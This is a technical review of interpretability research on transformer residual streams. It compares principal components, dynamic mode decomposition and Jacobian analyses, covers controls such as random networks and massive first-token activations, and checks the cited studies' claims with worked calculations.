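Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual-stream states of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model: one with the weights from before training, one with new random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones, and one that also kept the trained embeddings. In a further control, they replaced a trained model's token embeddings with a new random vector for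 every occurrence of a token.

A convincing label for a direction is poor evidence that the network learned that direction. For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen directions, then used each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the direction. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with fresh random vectors scored near chance. In the smallest model, random networks scored lower than trained ones.

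Heap and colleagues did find that directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few. This makes sense because random weights don't erase patterns in the input. If the input is x = Dz, where z contains a few active features, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which contains the same features along new directions. An untrained layer could therefore give similar updates to most occurrences of "bank", and PCA could then find a component that separates "bank" from other words. A component that follows a single word is thus less convincing evidence of something learned than one that follows a grammatical role across many words.

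*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the closest to this report's procedure because it uses principal components, though it computes them from states rather than from changes between layers. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights, averaged the token vectors within each sentence, and correlated the components at each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. Among 100 unrelated components, about five would reach this level by chance, and according to the paper, its correlations probably wouldn't survive a correction for the number of tests. A small classifier trained on the random network's vectors also predicted sentiment better than one might expect. This result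 is harder to attribute to chance, because the vectors still carry information about which words a review contains.

The paper recommends repeating the analysis on several random versions of the network. With B versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. It also suggests randomly rotating the residual stream as a control that takes little compute. This control is of limited use for PCA, because a rotation changes the directions but not the explained variance or the scores.

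Another control keeps the trained model but replaces the learned directions with random ones. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect how fine-tuning on examples had changed a model. It compared this change with the differences between 15 pairs of runs with different seeds. The change lay 15.9 standard deviations from this baseline with the autoencoder's directions and 16.4 with random ones. The change in the activations seems real, but detecting it didn't require learned directions. This control used only one random set. The paper also reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found random directions as good as trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and editing. A study of modes could score random directions in the same way and check whether they receive equally good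 labels.

Some properties do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compared OLMo 3 7B before and after training. They studied Jacobians, matrices that describe how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. The Jacobian of the whole network had an effective rank of about 326 at the start and 42 after training, so training concentrated the effect of small changes into fewer directions. (The paper calls this a drop of two orders of magnitude, but it is about eightfold.)

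Other patterns were already present before training. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped residual-stream coordinates whose values rose and fell together, and found that these groups explained more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same size. This held in all 32 layers of the untrained model, with a larger effect than in any trained model they tested. They also tested whether a coordinate's connections to several groups were linked to how strongly the layer amplified it. This link was significant in no layers before training, 14 partway through and 24 at the end. Results from the trained model alone would not have shown which of the two patterns came from learning.

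Neither a small nor a large number of dominant directions is always a sign of learning. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) measured the effective rank of the outputs of single attention heads in Pythia models. Heads in the first layer started at about 60, because random attention spreads over all positions, and fell to between 2 and 30 during training. Ranking heads by how much their effective rank changed would mainly pick out those that lost their initial randomness.

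*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) used untrained models and shuffled layers in a study of 150 short prompts. The study averaged the states over each prompt and measured the angle between successive updates. In trained GPT-2, the average angle was 0.78 radians for reasoning prompts and 0.31 for small changes of wording. In an untrained model, the differences between types of prompt fell below 0.05 radians. Successive steps in a random walk would be almost at right angles (1.57 radians), so the averaged updates seem to share much of their direction from layer to layer.

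Pandey and colleagues' shuffled-layer control is weaker, because they shuffled the states instead of the updates. They found, for example, that the two meanings of an ambiguous word moved steadily apart with depth, and that shuffling removed this order. But two random walks from the same starting point also move steadily apart, and shuffling their states would remove that order too. Their comparison with unambiguous words, which hardly separated, is better evidence. However, they describe the ratio for ambiguous words in one figure as coming from "mock data", so these results need to be repeated independently.

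### Reproducible components the model may not use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats measuring one thing and making a claim about another as a separate kind of error. An example is finding a concept in a network's vectors and concluding that the network computes with it. None of the controls above prevents this error. A component could exceed the noise threshold, appear in both halves of the text and be absent from the untrained model, yet have no effect on what the later layers or the output matrix compute.

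## What do the largest components contain in trained language models?

In several trained models, the largest component of the residual-stream states does little more than separate the first token of a text from the other tokens. The components after it depend heavily on which texts the researcher chose. Both findings concern states. There are fewer direct measurements of layer updates, and they mostly give the updates' length and rank, not their dominant directions.

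### Massive activations and the first token

Massive activations always occur in the same dimensions of the vector and hardly change from text to text, according to Sun and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). They occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are a thousand to a million times the typical activation.

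A small calculation shows how one such coordinate can capture the first component. Take 1,000 token vectors with 4,096 coordinates, each of which varies independently with a variance of 1. In a single vector, one coordinate has the value 5,000. The mean of that coordinate is then about 5, and its variance is about

5,000²/1,000 − 5² = 24,975

The other 4,095 coordinates have a combined variance of 4,095, so the outlying coordinate accounts for 86 per cent of the total. The first component lies almost exactly along that coordinate. One token scores 4,995 on this component and all the others score near −5. Without that token, each coordinate would account for only 0.02 per cent of the variance.

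Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a more general version for the uncentred states of one text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the total squared length of all the other vectors, and α the share of R that lies along the first vector. Projecting every vector onto the direction of the first one gives squared scores that add up to M + αR. The leading singular direction must do at least as well, so

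σ₁² ≥ M + αR

If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 999 others, its squared length is 10,000 times that of each. The leading direction then holds at least about 91 per cent of the total squared length (10,000/10,999), even if no other token's vector points the same way.

In all six models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues plotted, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, the states became concentrated and the first token's vector grew in the same layers. To test whether this growth caused the concentration, they deleted the output of the first MLP block in Llama 3 8B at the first token only. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to about a hundred times their length. An entropy measure of how evenly the squared length is spread over the components stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They interpret the concentration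 as the model compressing information in its middle layers. But if one token produces nearly all of the concentration, the spectrum contains very little information about how the other tokens' vectors are arranged.

In Delisle and Tan's measurements, excluding the first token ended the first component's dominance in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Massive activations at delimiters could explain the Qwen result, so excluding vectors by length is safer than excluding them by position.

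A small difference in the first component's share of the variance can also greatly change how many components are needed to reach a threshold. A first component that holds 99.5 per cent of the variance passes a 99 per cent threshold alone, but if it holds 97 per cent, further components must supply another 2 per cent. *DOTResize* (2025), a paper on shrinking models, counted the components needed for 99 per cent of the variance in the states of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and many early layers of Mistral needed far fewer than Llama's. The paper suggests that Mistral distributes its signal less widely, but a slightly more dominant first token would also lower the count.

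The first token's vector carries little about the content of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces its growth to one layer that abruptly amplifies it, after which its direction hardly varies with the input. A study of content can therefore reasonably leave out the first token. The model may still need it, because many attention heads direct most of their attention to it, a pattern known as an attention sink. In Llama 3 8B, the deletion also removed the attention sinks, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites an experiment in which a change to training suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) lists competing explanations of sinks, including that they are a by-product of attention weights having to add up to one and that they stop tokens from mixing too much.

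Layer updates are less affected by this problem, but they still have it. Passing the 1,000 positions from the example through 32 layers gives 32,000 states and 32,000 updates. If one layer writes the value 5,000, the next 27 layers carry it unchanged, and the layer after that removes it, the value appears in 28 states but only two updates. The 28 states supply about 84 per cent of the total squared length of all the states. The two updates supply 28 per cent of the total for updates if the other coordinates of the updates also have a variance of 1. If that variance is 0.1, which is plausible because updates tend to be smaller than states, they supply 79 per cent.

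### Vectors that grow with depth

Length is the second large contributor. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* measured updates directly in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 16 million tokens from six kinds of text. The updates grew longer throughout the network, and this growth accelerated sharply in roughly the last fifth of the layers, by up to a factor of ten.

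One of the main results on Llama 3.1 8B comes from Fernando and Guitchounts, who report that later layers need fewer components than early ones to explain the same amount of variance. They recorded the states at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, which avoids the first token. But their method fits one PCA to the states of all layers together, and the longest vectors have the most influence on that fit. Because the vectors grow longer with depth, later layers have the most influence, which affects how we should interpret the result.

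Suppose an early layer's states vary only along the first axis, with a variance of 1, and a late layer's states vary only along the second axis, with a variance of 100. The first principal component of the pooled states is then the second axis, which explains all of the late layer's variance and none of the early layer's, even though each layer uses exactly one dimension. Later layers may well be simpler, but showing that would require decomposing each layer separately.

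Lee and Vijayan rescaled every vector to the same length, so growth in vector length can't explain why 30 components held 40 to 90 per cent of the variance of the states in their six models. The first token probably contributes little to that variance either. In a prompt of forty tokens, it makes up 2.5 per cent of the rows and, after rescaling, the same share of the total squared length, though centring can raise that share if the other vectors have a large mean in common. Some of the 30 components may describe the average path from layer to layer, which is the same for every token, because Lee and Vijayan subtracted one mean from all layers.

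### What the other components follow

Lee and Vijayan tested whether the components reflect the puzzles in their prompts. For each component and layer, they predicted the score of the answer word from the scores of the question word and the separator between them. For each model and task, they averaged the three highest values of R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, over all layers and components. These averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, but were at most 0.02 when they shuffled the answers. Only a few components gave good predictions, and they weren't simply the largest ones. In GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, the ninth component gave good predictions consistently across layers on the antonym task.

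The number of large components also depends on the prompts. In a 2026 forum post, Guda describes measurements of states in ten instruction-tuned models. The leading part of the variance had an effective dimension of about 4 on 224 short questions (14 groups of 16 rewordings) and about 14 on 96 open-ended story prompts. Adding clutter or changing the required format hardly affected the dimension, but including more distinct questions raised it. A claim that a model "uses 30 dimensions" therefore means little without a description of the text used to measure it.

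Guda also measured the angle between the main directions of variance and the predicted token's direction in the output matrix. It averaged 84 to 87 degrees, which Guda considers striking. But two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically lie within about a degree of 90, so the predicted token's direction is, if anything, slightly closer to a main direction of variance than a random direction would be. A component at such an angle can also still affect the output. At 85 degrees, a score of 100 on the component moves the state by almost 9 units along the predicted token's direction.

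*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which components change when the states change abruptly. For the last token of each prompt in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it measured the overall similarity of neighbouring layers with centred kernel alignment, and used canonical correlations to compare the layers' scores on their leading components. The scores on the first component stayed almost the same from layer to layer. The scores on the first three together changed sharply around layers 4 and 12, where the overall similarity also dropped. Across layers, the two similarity measures had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets. On a fifth, the correlation was only 0.41, and using the first four components gave a closer match. The paper concluded that the second and third components account for most of the shift.

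This match is partly a result of the method, because centred kernel alignment gives the most weight to components with large eigenvalues. The paper also notes that the largest eigenvalues are nearly identical. The third and fourth components can therefore easily swap places between two layers, which would change the top three without introducing a new direction. The drop disappeared in the comparison of the top ten components, which fits this explanation, although averaging over more components could also have hidden it.

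The same study removed components from the states at layer 12 while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Without the first component, 87 per cent of the answers kept their meaning, and 62 per cent changed only in their stock phrases, such as "Sure! Here is the response". In the paper's example, removing the top three components made the model discuss each option in turn. Removing them at layer 6 or 20 in that example didn't affect the final answer. The largest component here seems to concern the reply's format, which is plausible for a chat model at the point where its reply begins but may not hold for other models or positions.

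### Early, middle and late layers

Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied the path of a prompt's average state through the layers of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used PCA only for plots, so their results concern the shape of the path and not its principal components. In all three models, states at neighbouring layers differed most in the first quarter of the layers, least in the middle half, and somewhat more again at the end. The paths bent most sharply between about 20 and 45 per cent of the way through the layers.

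If an update is at right angles to the incoming state, the cosine between neighbouring states is 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the length of the update divided by that of the state. GPT-2's early layers, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.55, would then have updates 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as the states, and its middle layers, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85, would have updates 0.6 to 1.0 times as long. The middle-layer updates would be surprisingly large for layers that supposedly change little.

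The first token may also distort these averages. In a ten-token prompt whose first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, that vector contributes at least 11 times as much to the average as the other nine combined. Some prompts are single words such as "cat", which GPT-2 may process as only a first token. Pandey and colleagues found that prompts about animals, vehicles or emotions moved closer to others in their category in the later layers. If the comparison group included longer prompts, some of this convergence could reflect prompt length instead of meaning.

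| Study | Object | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and Guitchounts | states, components needed | most | fewer | fewest |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | states including the first token, spread over components | wide | very narrow | wider again |
| *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* | states, effective rank | rises | roughly level | narrows |
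| The same study | updates, effective rank | below the peak | highest | lower in seven of eight models |
| Pandey and colleagues | averaged states, similarity of neighbouring layers | low | high | slightly lower |

The middle layers look very narrow in one study of states and fairly wide in another. Differences between the measures probably explain much of this gap. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use an entropy that depends on squared singular values, so a single long vector affects it more than it affects effective rank.

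*A Geometric Perspective* gives the most direct comparison of updates by depth. The updates' effective rank was highest in the middle layers of all eight models, and late updates were longer but spread over fewer directions. If this also holds for other models, a few modes should describe late updates better than middle-layer updates. However, the paper reports ranks, so we don't know how much variance the first ten directions would explain, or whether late layers share those directions.

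### Attention and MLP outputs

Fernando and Guitchounts found that the MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B changed the last token's state more than the attention blocks did. The state moved farther across the MLP blocks, and the states before and after attention were more similar than those before and after the MLP blocks.

The relative size of attention and MLP outputs varies by model and depth. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* reports that in roughly the first fifth of the layers, MLP outputs were 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as attention outputs in the Qwen2.5 models, while OLMo2 was more balanced. The two outputs were closer in length in the middle layers, and MLP outputs dominated again at the end in both families. If the two outputs are uncorrelated, a ratio of 2.4 to 3.2 means the MLP block supplies about 85 to 91 per cent of the update's squared length.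 The components of whole-layer updates could then mostly describe the MLP block and miss a pattern prominent in attention.

Wang and colleagues found that attention's output is more concentrated than the MLP block's, so attention may still supply some of the leading directions. But *How Language Models Compress and Compare* reports that attention raised the effective rank of the stream and the MLP block lowered it in all six combinations of model and dataset. These results are compatible, because a block's output can spread over many directions and still add most to those already strong in the stream.

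### From states to updates

High correlations between layers reveal little about the directions of the updates. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the values of most coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B correlated above 0.8 from one recording point to the next, even in the earliest layers, and more strongly later on. If the update to a coordinate is independent of its incoming value, a correlation of r means that

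variance of the update / variance of the incoming value = 1/r² − 1

A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with an update that has 56 per cent of the incoming variance, and a correlation of 0.95 with one that has 11 per cent. The correlation limits the size of such updates but not their direction. Razzhigaev and colleagues reported near-linear fits between states, which have a similar weakness.

The angle between an update and its own state also doesn't show whether updates and states have different components. *A Geometric Perspective* found the two nearly perpendicular at all depths, but updates can be perpendicular to their own states and still span the same plane as the states. This happens, for example, when two tokens with states (10, 0) and (0, 10) receive updates (0, 1) and (1, 0). Only a direct comparison of the two decompositions can show whether the components differ.

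None of the studies above reports that comparison for layer updates. They also don't report how much variance the leading update modes explain at each layer, with and without the longest vectors, or whether one layer's modes recur in the next. Decomposing the attention and MLP outputs separately, along with their cross terms, would show which block produces each mode. One run of an open model could provide all of these measurements, using the running totals for each layer and a few additional cross-covariances.

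## What changes when modes come from a fitted layer-to-layer map?

PCA finds the directions along which vectors spread most, while dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits the linear map that best predicts each state from the state one layer earlier. DMD's modes are the eigenvectors of that map, the vectors that the map only multiplies by a number. That number, the eigenvalue, describes how the mode grows, decays or rotates from one layer to the next.

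### Fitting the map

Write the states entering the layers as the columns of a matrix X, and the states one layer later as the columns of Y, so that each column of Y is what the same column of X became. (The update matrix has vectors as rows, but most papers on DMD use columns.) DMD chooses the matrix A that minimises the total squared error ‖Y − AX‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

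The factor YXᵀ describes how the later states vary with the earlier ones.

With limited text, one usually fits a map of lower rank. Kayal and Dashti had 100 prompts for each exam subject and 36 layer steps in Qwen2.5-3B, which gives 3,600 pairs of states. A full map between 2,048-dimensional states has 4.2 million entries, so they fitted a map of rank 100. Leaving out a rescaling step that doesn't change the modes, the calculation is:

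1. Apply an SVD to X and keep the r largest singular values, so that X ≈ UΣVᵀ.
2. Compute the small matrix Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹, which is the map restricted to the r directions in U.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w of Ã.
4. Turn each w into a direction in the residual stream, YVΣ⁻¹w, which is the mode.

Step 1 selects directions by variance, so DMD at reduced rank depends on variance too. A direction in which the states barely vary drops out before the fit, even if later layers depend on it.

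Subtracting X from both sides of Y ≈ AX gives

Y − X ≈ (A − I)X

where I is the identity matrix. The columns of Y − X are the layer updates, so a full-rank fit also predicts updates, using the matrix A − I. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as A, and each eigenvalue is smaller by 1. A mode with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 therefore contributes nothing to the predicted updates, however prominent it is in the states.

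### Growth, decay and rotation

If a mode has an eigenvalue of 1.05, the map lengthens a vector along that mode by 5 per cent. If the same map applied at ten successive layers, the vector would grow by 63 per cent in total. An eigenvalue of 0.9 would leave about 35 per cent of the original length after ten layers.

Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, such as 0.9 ± 0.3i, which describe a plane instead of a single direction. In suitable coordinates, each application of the map turns vectors in that plane by about 18 degrees and multiplies their length by about 0.95, the absolute value of 0.9 + 0.3i.

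The eigenvectors of a map need not be perpendicular. Take

A = [1.1 1; 0 0.9]

The map A has eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.9, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, −0.2), which are only 11 degrees apart. Principal components, by contrast, are always perpendicular. A map with a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors is called normal, and A is far from normal.

Eigenvalues can be a poor guide to what a non-normal map does over a few layers. The state (0, 1) equals 5 × (1, 0) − 5 × (1, −0.2), so its components along the two modes are large and nearly cancel. The state becomes (1, 0.9) after one layer and (2, 0.81) after two. Its length more than doubles, although no mode grows by more than 10 per cent per layer.

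PCA describes the same layer quite differently. If the incoming states spread equally in all directions, the first principal component of the updates lies exactly halfway between the two modes and explains 99.99 per cent of the variance. One direction is enough to describe the updates, but it doesn't show that one mode grows while the other decays.

The eigenvalues of a non-normal map can also be sensitive to small errors. Changing the 0 in A to −0.02 changes the eigenvalues from 1.1 and 0.9 to 1 ± 0.1i, so growth and decay become rotation. In a normal map, an error of this size moves each eigenvalue by at most 0.02.

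### The Koopman operator

A transformer layer is non-linear, so a single matrix can only approximate it. The Koopman operator avoids the approximation by describing functions of the state instead of the state itself. Let F be the layer, so that F(x) is the state that follows x, and let g be any number one can compute from a state, such as its length or its first coordinate. The operator K turns g into a new function, which gives the value of g one layer later:

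(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even if F isn't, because the next value of g₁ + g₂ is the next value of g₁ plus the next value of g₂. For example, suppose the state is a positive number x and each layer squares it. Squaring isn't linear in x, but ln x doubles at each layer, so it behaves like a mode with an eigenvalue of 2.

The space of possible functions is infinite, but a calculation can use only a finite list of them. The description is exact only if the next-layer value of every function on the list is a linear combination of the current values of functions on the same list. In the squaring example, ln x alone meets this condition, but x alone does not. Ordinary DMD uses only the coordinates of the state, and extended versions add non-linear functions. The DMD modes that some papers call "Koopman modes" are therefore approximations, and their quality depends on the chosen functions.

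### How the fitted map differs from a Jacobian

The Jacobian of a layer is also a matrix, but it describes how the output responds to a tiny change in one particular input. For the layer that squares its input, the Jacobian is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3. DMD instead fits one number to both examples by least squares, which gives (1 × 1 + 3 × 9)/(1 + 9) = 2.8. This differs from both Jacobians and from their average of 4.

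The fitted map also depends on correlations in the text. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, the fit can't show which of them affects the layer's output, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of each coordinate separately.

| Object | Calculated from | Its directions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of updates | the spread of the updates | always perpendicular |
| DMD modes | one linear map fitted to many pairs of states | eigenvectors, often not perpendicular |
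| Jacobian modes | the slope of a layer at one input, or an average over inputs | eigenvectors, or separate input and output directions |

The input and output directions in the last row come from an SVD of the Jacobian. The leading right singular vectors are the input changes to which the layer responds most strongly, and the corresponding left singular vectors are the directions in which the output changes.

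Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They found that about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian were complex and concluded that models route information through rotations at every depth. The percentage alone is weak evidence for this, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers also has almost 99 per cent complex eigenvalues on average.

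Their measurements of non-normality are more informative. They compare the sum of a Jacobian's squared eigenvalue magnitudes with its total squared size to get a score that is 0 for a normal matrix and close to 1 for a strongly non-normal one. The example matrix A scores 0.58. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones, which means the eigenvalues account for about 17 per cent of the squared size early on and 78 per cent later. Fernando and Guitchounts call the early layers "near-pure rotators", which is misleading, because a pure rotation is a normal map and would score 0.

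Most of the trend towards normality comes from the residual connection. A layer's Jacobian is I + R, where I passes the incoming state through unchanged and R describes how the update responds to it. The sum looked more symmetric as R became a smaller part of it. R itself remained strongly non-normal at every layer, so methods that assume perpendicular eigenvectors are no safer for late-layer updates than for early-layer ones.

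Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether non-normality matters when layers combine. They multiplied the average Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the product had an effective rank of 7.1. When they removed each layer's non-normal part but kept its eigenvalues, the effective rank rose to 45.4. The same change made little difference in an untrained OLMo model. Two networks with identical eigenvalues at every layer can therefore pass on small changes very differently.

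These Jacobians leave out much of what attention does. The calculation runs each block on a single token, so attention can't bring in information from other tokens.

*Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2025) studied R, the Jacobian without the residual connection, in more than 30 language models, keeping the other tokens in place. The leading singular vectors of different layers aligned in trained models but not in untrained ones. By contrast, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the leading directions of neighbouring layers aligned hardly better than chance.

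Aubry and colleagues compare the layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other, while Fernando and Guitchounts compare one layer's output directions with the next layer's input directions. If every layer has the first axis as its input direction and the second axis as its output direction, the layers align perfectly by Aubry and colleagues' measure and not at all by Fernando and Guitchounts'. R is then [0 0; 1 0], whose only eigenvalue is 0, so its eigenvalues don't reveal the pattern the layers share.

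In Aubry and colleagues' data, models with stronger alignment also did better on standard benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. However, the alignment score isn't zero for unrelated directions. It divides the mismatch between two layers by the sum of the leading singular values. With ten equal singular values and unrelated directions, the score is 1 − 1/√10, or 0.68. It also rises as the singular values become more equal, which might explain part of the correlation with benchmark results.

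### How linear is the change from layer to layer?

For Qwen2.5-3B, Kayal and Dashti report an average prediction error of 0.184 over 57 subjects, so the predicted state misses the real one by about 18 per cent of its length. They convert each error e into explained variance as 1 − e², which gives about 0.99 for the middle layers. Explained variance was only 0.35 at the second layer step, 0.48 at the third and 0.73 at the last. The median over all steps was between 0.987 and 0.998 in seven Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that the middle of the network is nearly linear.

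This formula for explained variance compares the map with a prediction of zero, so a score of 0.99 is less decisive than it sounds. When the update is a tenth as long as the resulting state, predicting no change has a relative error of 0.1 and also scores 0.99.

Kayal and Dashti did make this comparison on five subjects. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.245, compared with 0.190 for the fitted map. The error of the no-change prediction is simply the update, so the share of the update's squared size that the map explains is roughly

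1 − (0.190/0.245)² ≈ 0.40

About 60 per cent remains unexplained. The estimate is rough because both errors are averages over layers, and the first few steps have much larger errors than the rest. It may also understate the fitted map's performance, because the map has only 100 directions to reproduce the incoming state, while the no-change prediction keeps all 2,048. Fitting the updates directly and reporting the result for each layer would avoid both problems.

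A few very large coordinates could also inflate the fit. Suppose one coordinate stays at 100 while a layer completely replaces the rest of the state, which has length 10. Predicting only the large coordinate still gives an explained variance of 0.99. This is a realistic concern for Qwen2.5 models, given how completely one component dominated the 7B model's states in Delisle and Tan's measurements.

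*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more suitable check. It rescales the states so that no direction dominates, then divides the fit's error by the size of the update. A ratio of 0 means a perfect linear fit, and a ratio of 1 means the map does no better than predicting no change. Without the rescaling, the ratio for Kayal and Dashti's five subjects is about 0.78. Kim and colleagues warn that the ratio can be high simply because an update is tiny, so they treat it mainly as a sign of whether the fit is reliable.

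Kayal and Dashti also tried a non-linear version of DMD, based on the distances between states. Its lowest error was 0.64, much worse than predicting no change, and five of the ten settings tested had errors above 2, worse than predicting zero. They conclude that a linear map is sufficient, but this kind of non-linear model evidently didn't suit the data. A small neural network trained to predict the updates would better test how much a linear map misses.

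### Do the topic subspaces describe change?

Kayal and Dashti build each topic subspace from the 50 modes that contribute most to reconstructing the subject's states. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subject's nearest neighbour was in the same broad category, such as science or humanities, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent by chance. The split-half test also succeeded in the other six models, with match rates of 93 to 100 per cent.

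It is less clear that the subspaces describe how the model changes its states. Because Kayal and Dashti rank modes by their contribution to the states, a mode that hardly changes can rank first. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare their results with a static baseline, such as the leading principal components of each subject's states.

One of the paper's results suggests that the static baseline would do nearly as well. With all 100 modes instead of 50, the match with broad categories was still 72 per cent. The span of all 100 modes doesn't depend on the eigenvectors, because step 4 multiplies YVΣ⁻¹ by every w, which mixes its columns without changing their span. Selecting modes by their eigenvalues or eigenvectors therefore added nothing to this result. If neighbouring states are similar, so that Y is close to X, the span of the modes is also close to that of U, the leading principal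 directions of the states.

Some of the groupings are still interesting. Econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their nearest neighbours. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply a shared quantitative computation to these subjects. They think the grouping departs from similarity in meaning, but they measured that similarity from the subjects' names, not the exam questions. The questions may be more alike than the names.

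They also made no interventions on the modes, so their results don't show whether the model uses these directions.

### Eigenvalues need no sign or rotation

Suppose we describe the residual stream with new coordinates Tx, where T is any invertible matrix. The map A becomes TAT⁻¹. If Av = λv, then

(TAT⁻¹)(Tv) = λ(Tv)

so the eigenvalue is the same and only the description of the eigenvector changes. Reversing the sign of v makes no difference to λ either. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix also survive a rotation, but they change if we stretch an axis, whereas those of a map do not. Dhor and Chen therefore propose a model's DMD eigenvalues as a fingerprint that needs no conventions about signs or axes. Only their order is arbitrary.

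They fitted a separate map to each layer they studied. Instead of the raw state they usually used 32 functions of it, some linear and some non-linear, and they treated the attention output as an input from outside:

functions of the next state = A × functions of the current state + B × attention output

To test whether the eigenvalues are reproducible, two maps were fitted on separate halves of the text and their eigenvalues were matched. In theory, the largest difference between matched eigenvalues should shrink in proportion to M^−0.5, where M is the number of samples, so four times the data should halve it.

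| Measurement | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of convergence | −0.286 | −0.329 | −0.506 |
| Data needed to halve the difference | 11 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| Largest growing eigenvalue | 1.137 | 1.107 | 1.291 |
| Measured growth in vector length per layer | 1.111 | 1.077 | 1.326 |
| Prediction error with a map for each layer | 0.263 | 0.326 | 0.244 |
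| Prediction error with one map for all layers | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.291 |

The differences shrank in all three models, but only Qwen3-8B-Base reached the theoretical rate. Even in that model, the median difference had an exponent of −0.338, so most eigenvalues converged more slowly than that rate. The exponent also depended on the number of functions. In GPT-2 Small, it was −0.504 with 8 functions and −0.239 with 128.

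Eigenvalues that need no sign convention can still depend on how one sets up the fit. Attention computes its output from the same residual stream, so it isn't really an outside input. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the attention output that the current state could predict, the eigenvalues shifted by five to nine times as much as they differed between halves of the text. Two researchers could therefore measure the eigenvalues precisely and still disagree because they treated attention differently.

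The directions were also less reproducible than the eigenvalues. In GPT-2 Small, Dhor and Chen selected the 16 modes most closely tied to one behaviour and repeated the selection with new samples of text. The subspaces spanned by the selected modes had a median agreement of only 0.29.

One of their results seems to tie an eigenvalue to something that can be measured independently. When they added the logarithm of the state's length to the list of functions, the largest growing eigenvalue was 1.107, which means growth of 10.7 per cent per layer, compared with a measured 7.7 per cent for the length of the vectors. This rough agreement is suggestive, but adding the logarithm doesn't account for it. If vectors lengthen by a constant factor g, the logarithm of their length rises by ln g at each layer, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1, not g. An eigenvalue of g would belong to the length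 itself, or to coordinates that grow in proportion to it.

### Directions of variance and directions of transport

Dhor and Chen argue that the directions that hold the most variance at one layer can't be the same as the directions along which the fitted map A carries information to later layers. Principal components are perpendicular. If they were also the eigenvectors of A, then A would have a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors and would be normal. Dhor and Chen's fitted maps are far from normal, so at least some of the modes, which are the eigenvectors of A, must differ from the principal components.

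Their formal theorem also assumes that every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude, which the table contradicts for all three models. The argument about right angles doesn't need this assumption, but it shows only that the two sets of directions differ, not how much they differ or which set is more useful.

The size of the difference depends partly on the choice of units. In the example matrix A, multiplying the second coordinate by 5 turns the eigenvectors into (1, 0) and (1, −1), which are 45 degrees apart instead of 11. The eigenvalues remain 1.1 and 0.9. Dhor and Chen rescale their functions before fitting, so their measure of non-normality applies to the rescaled functions and doesn't directly apply to the residual stream.

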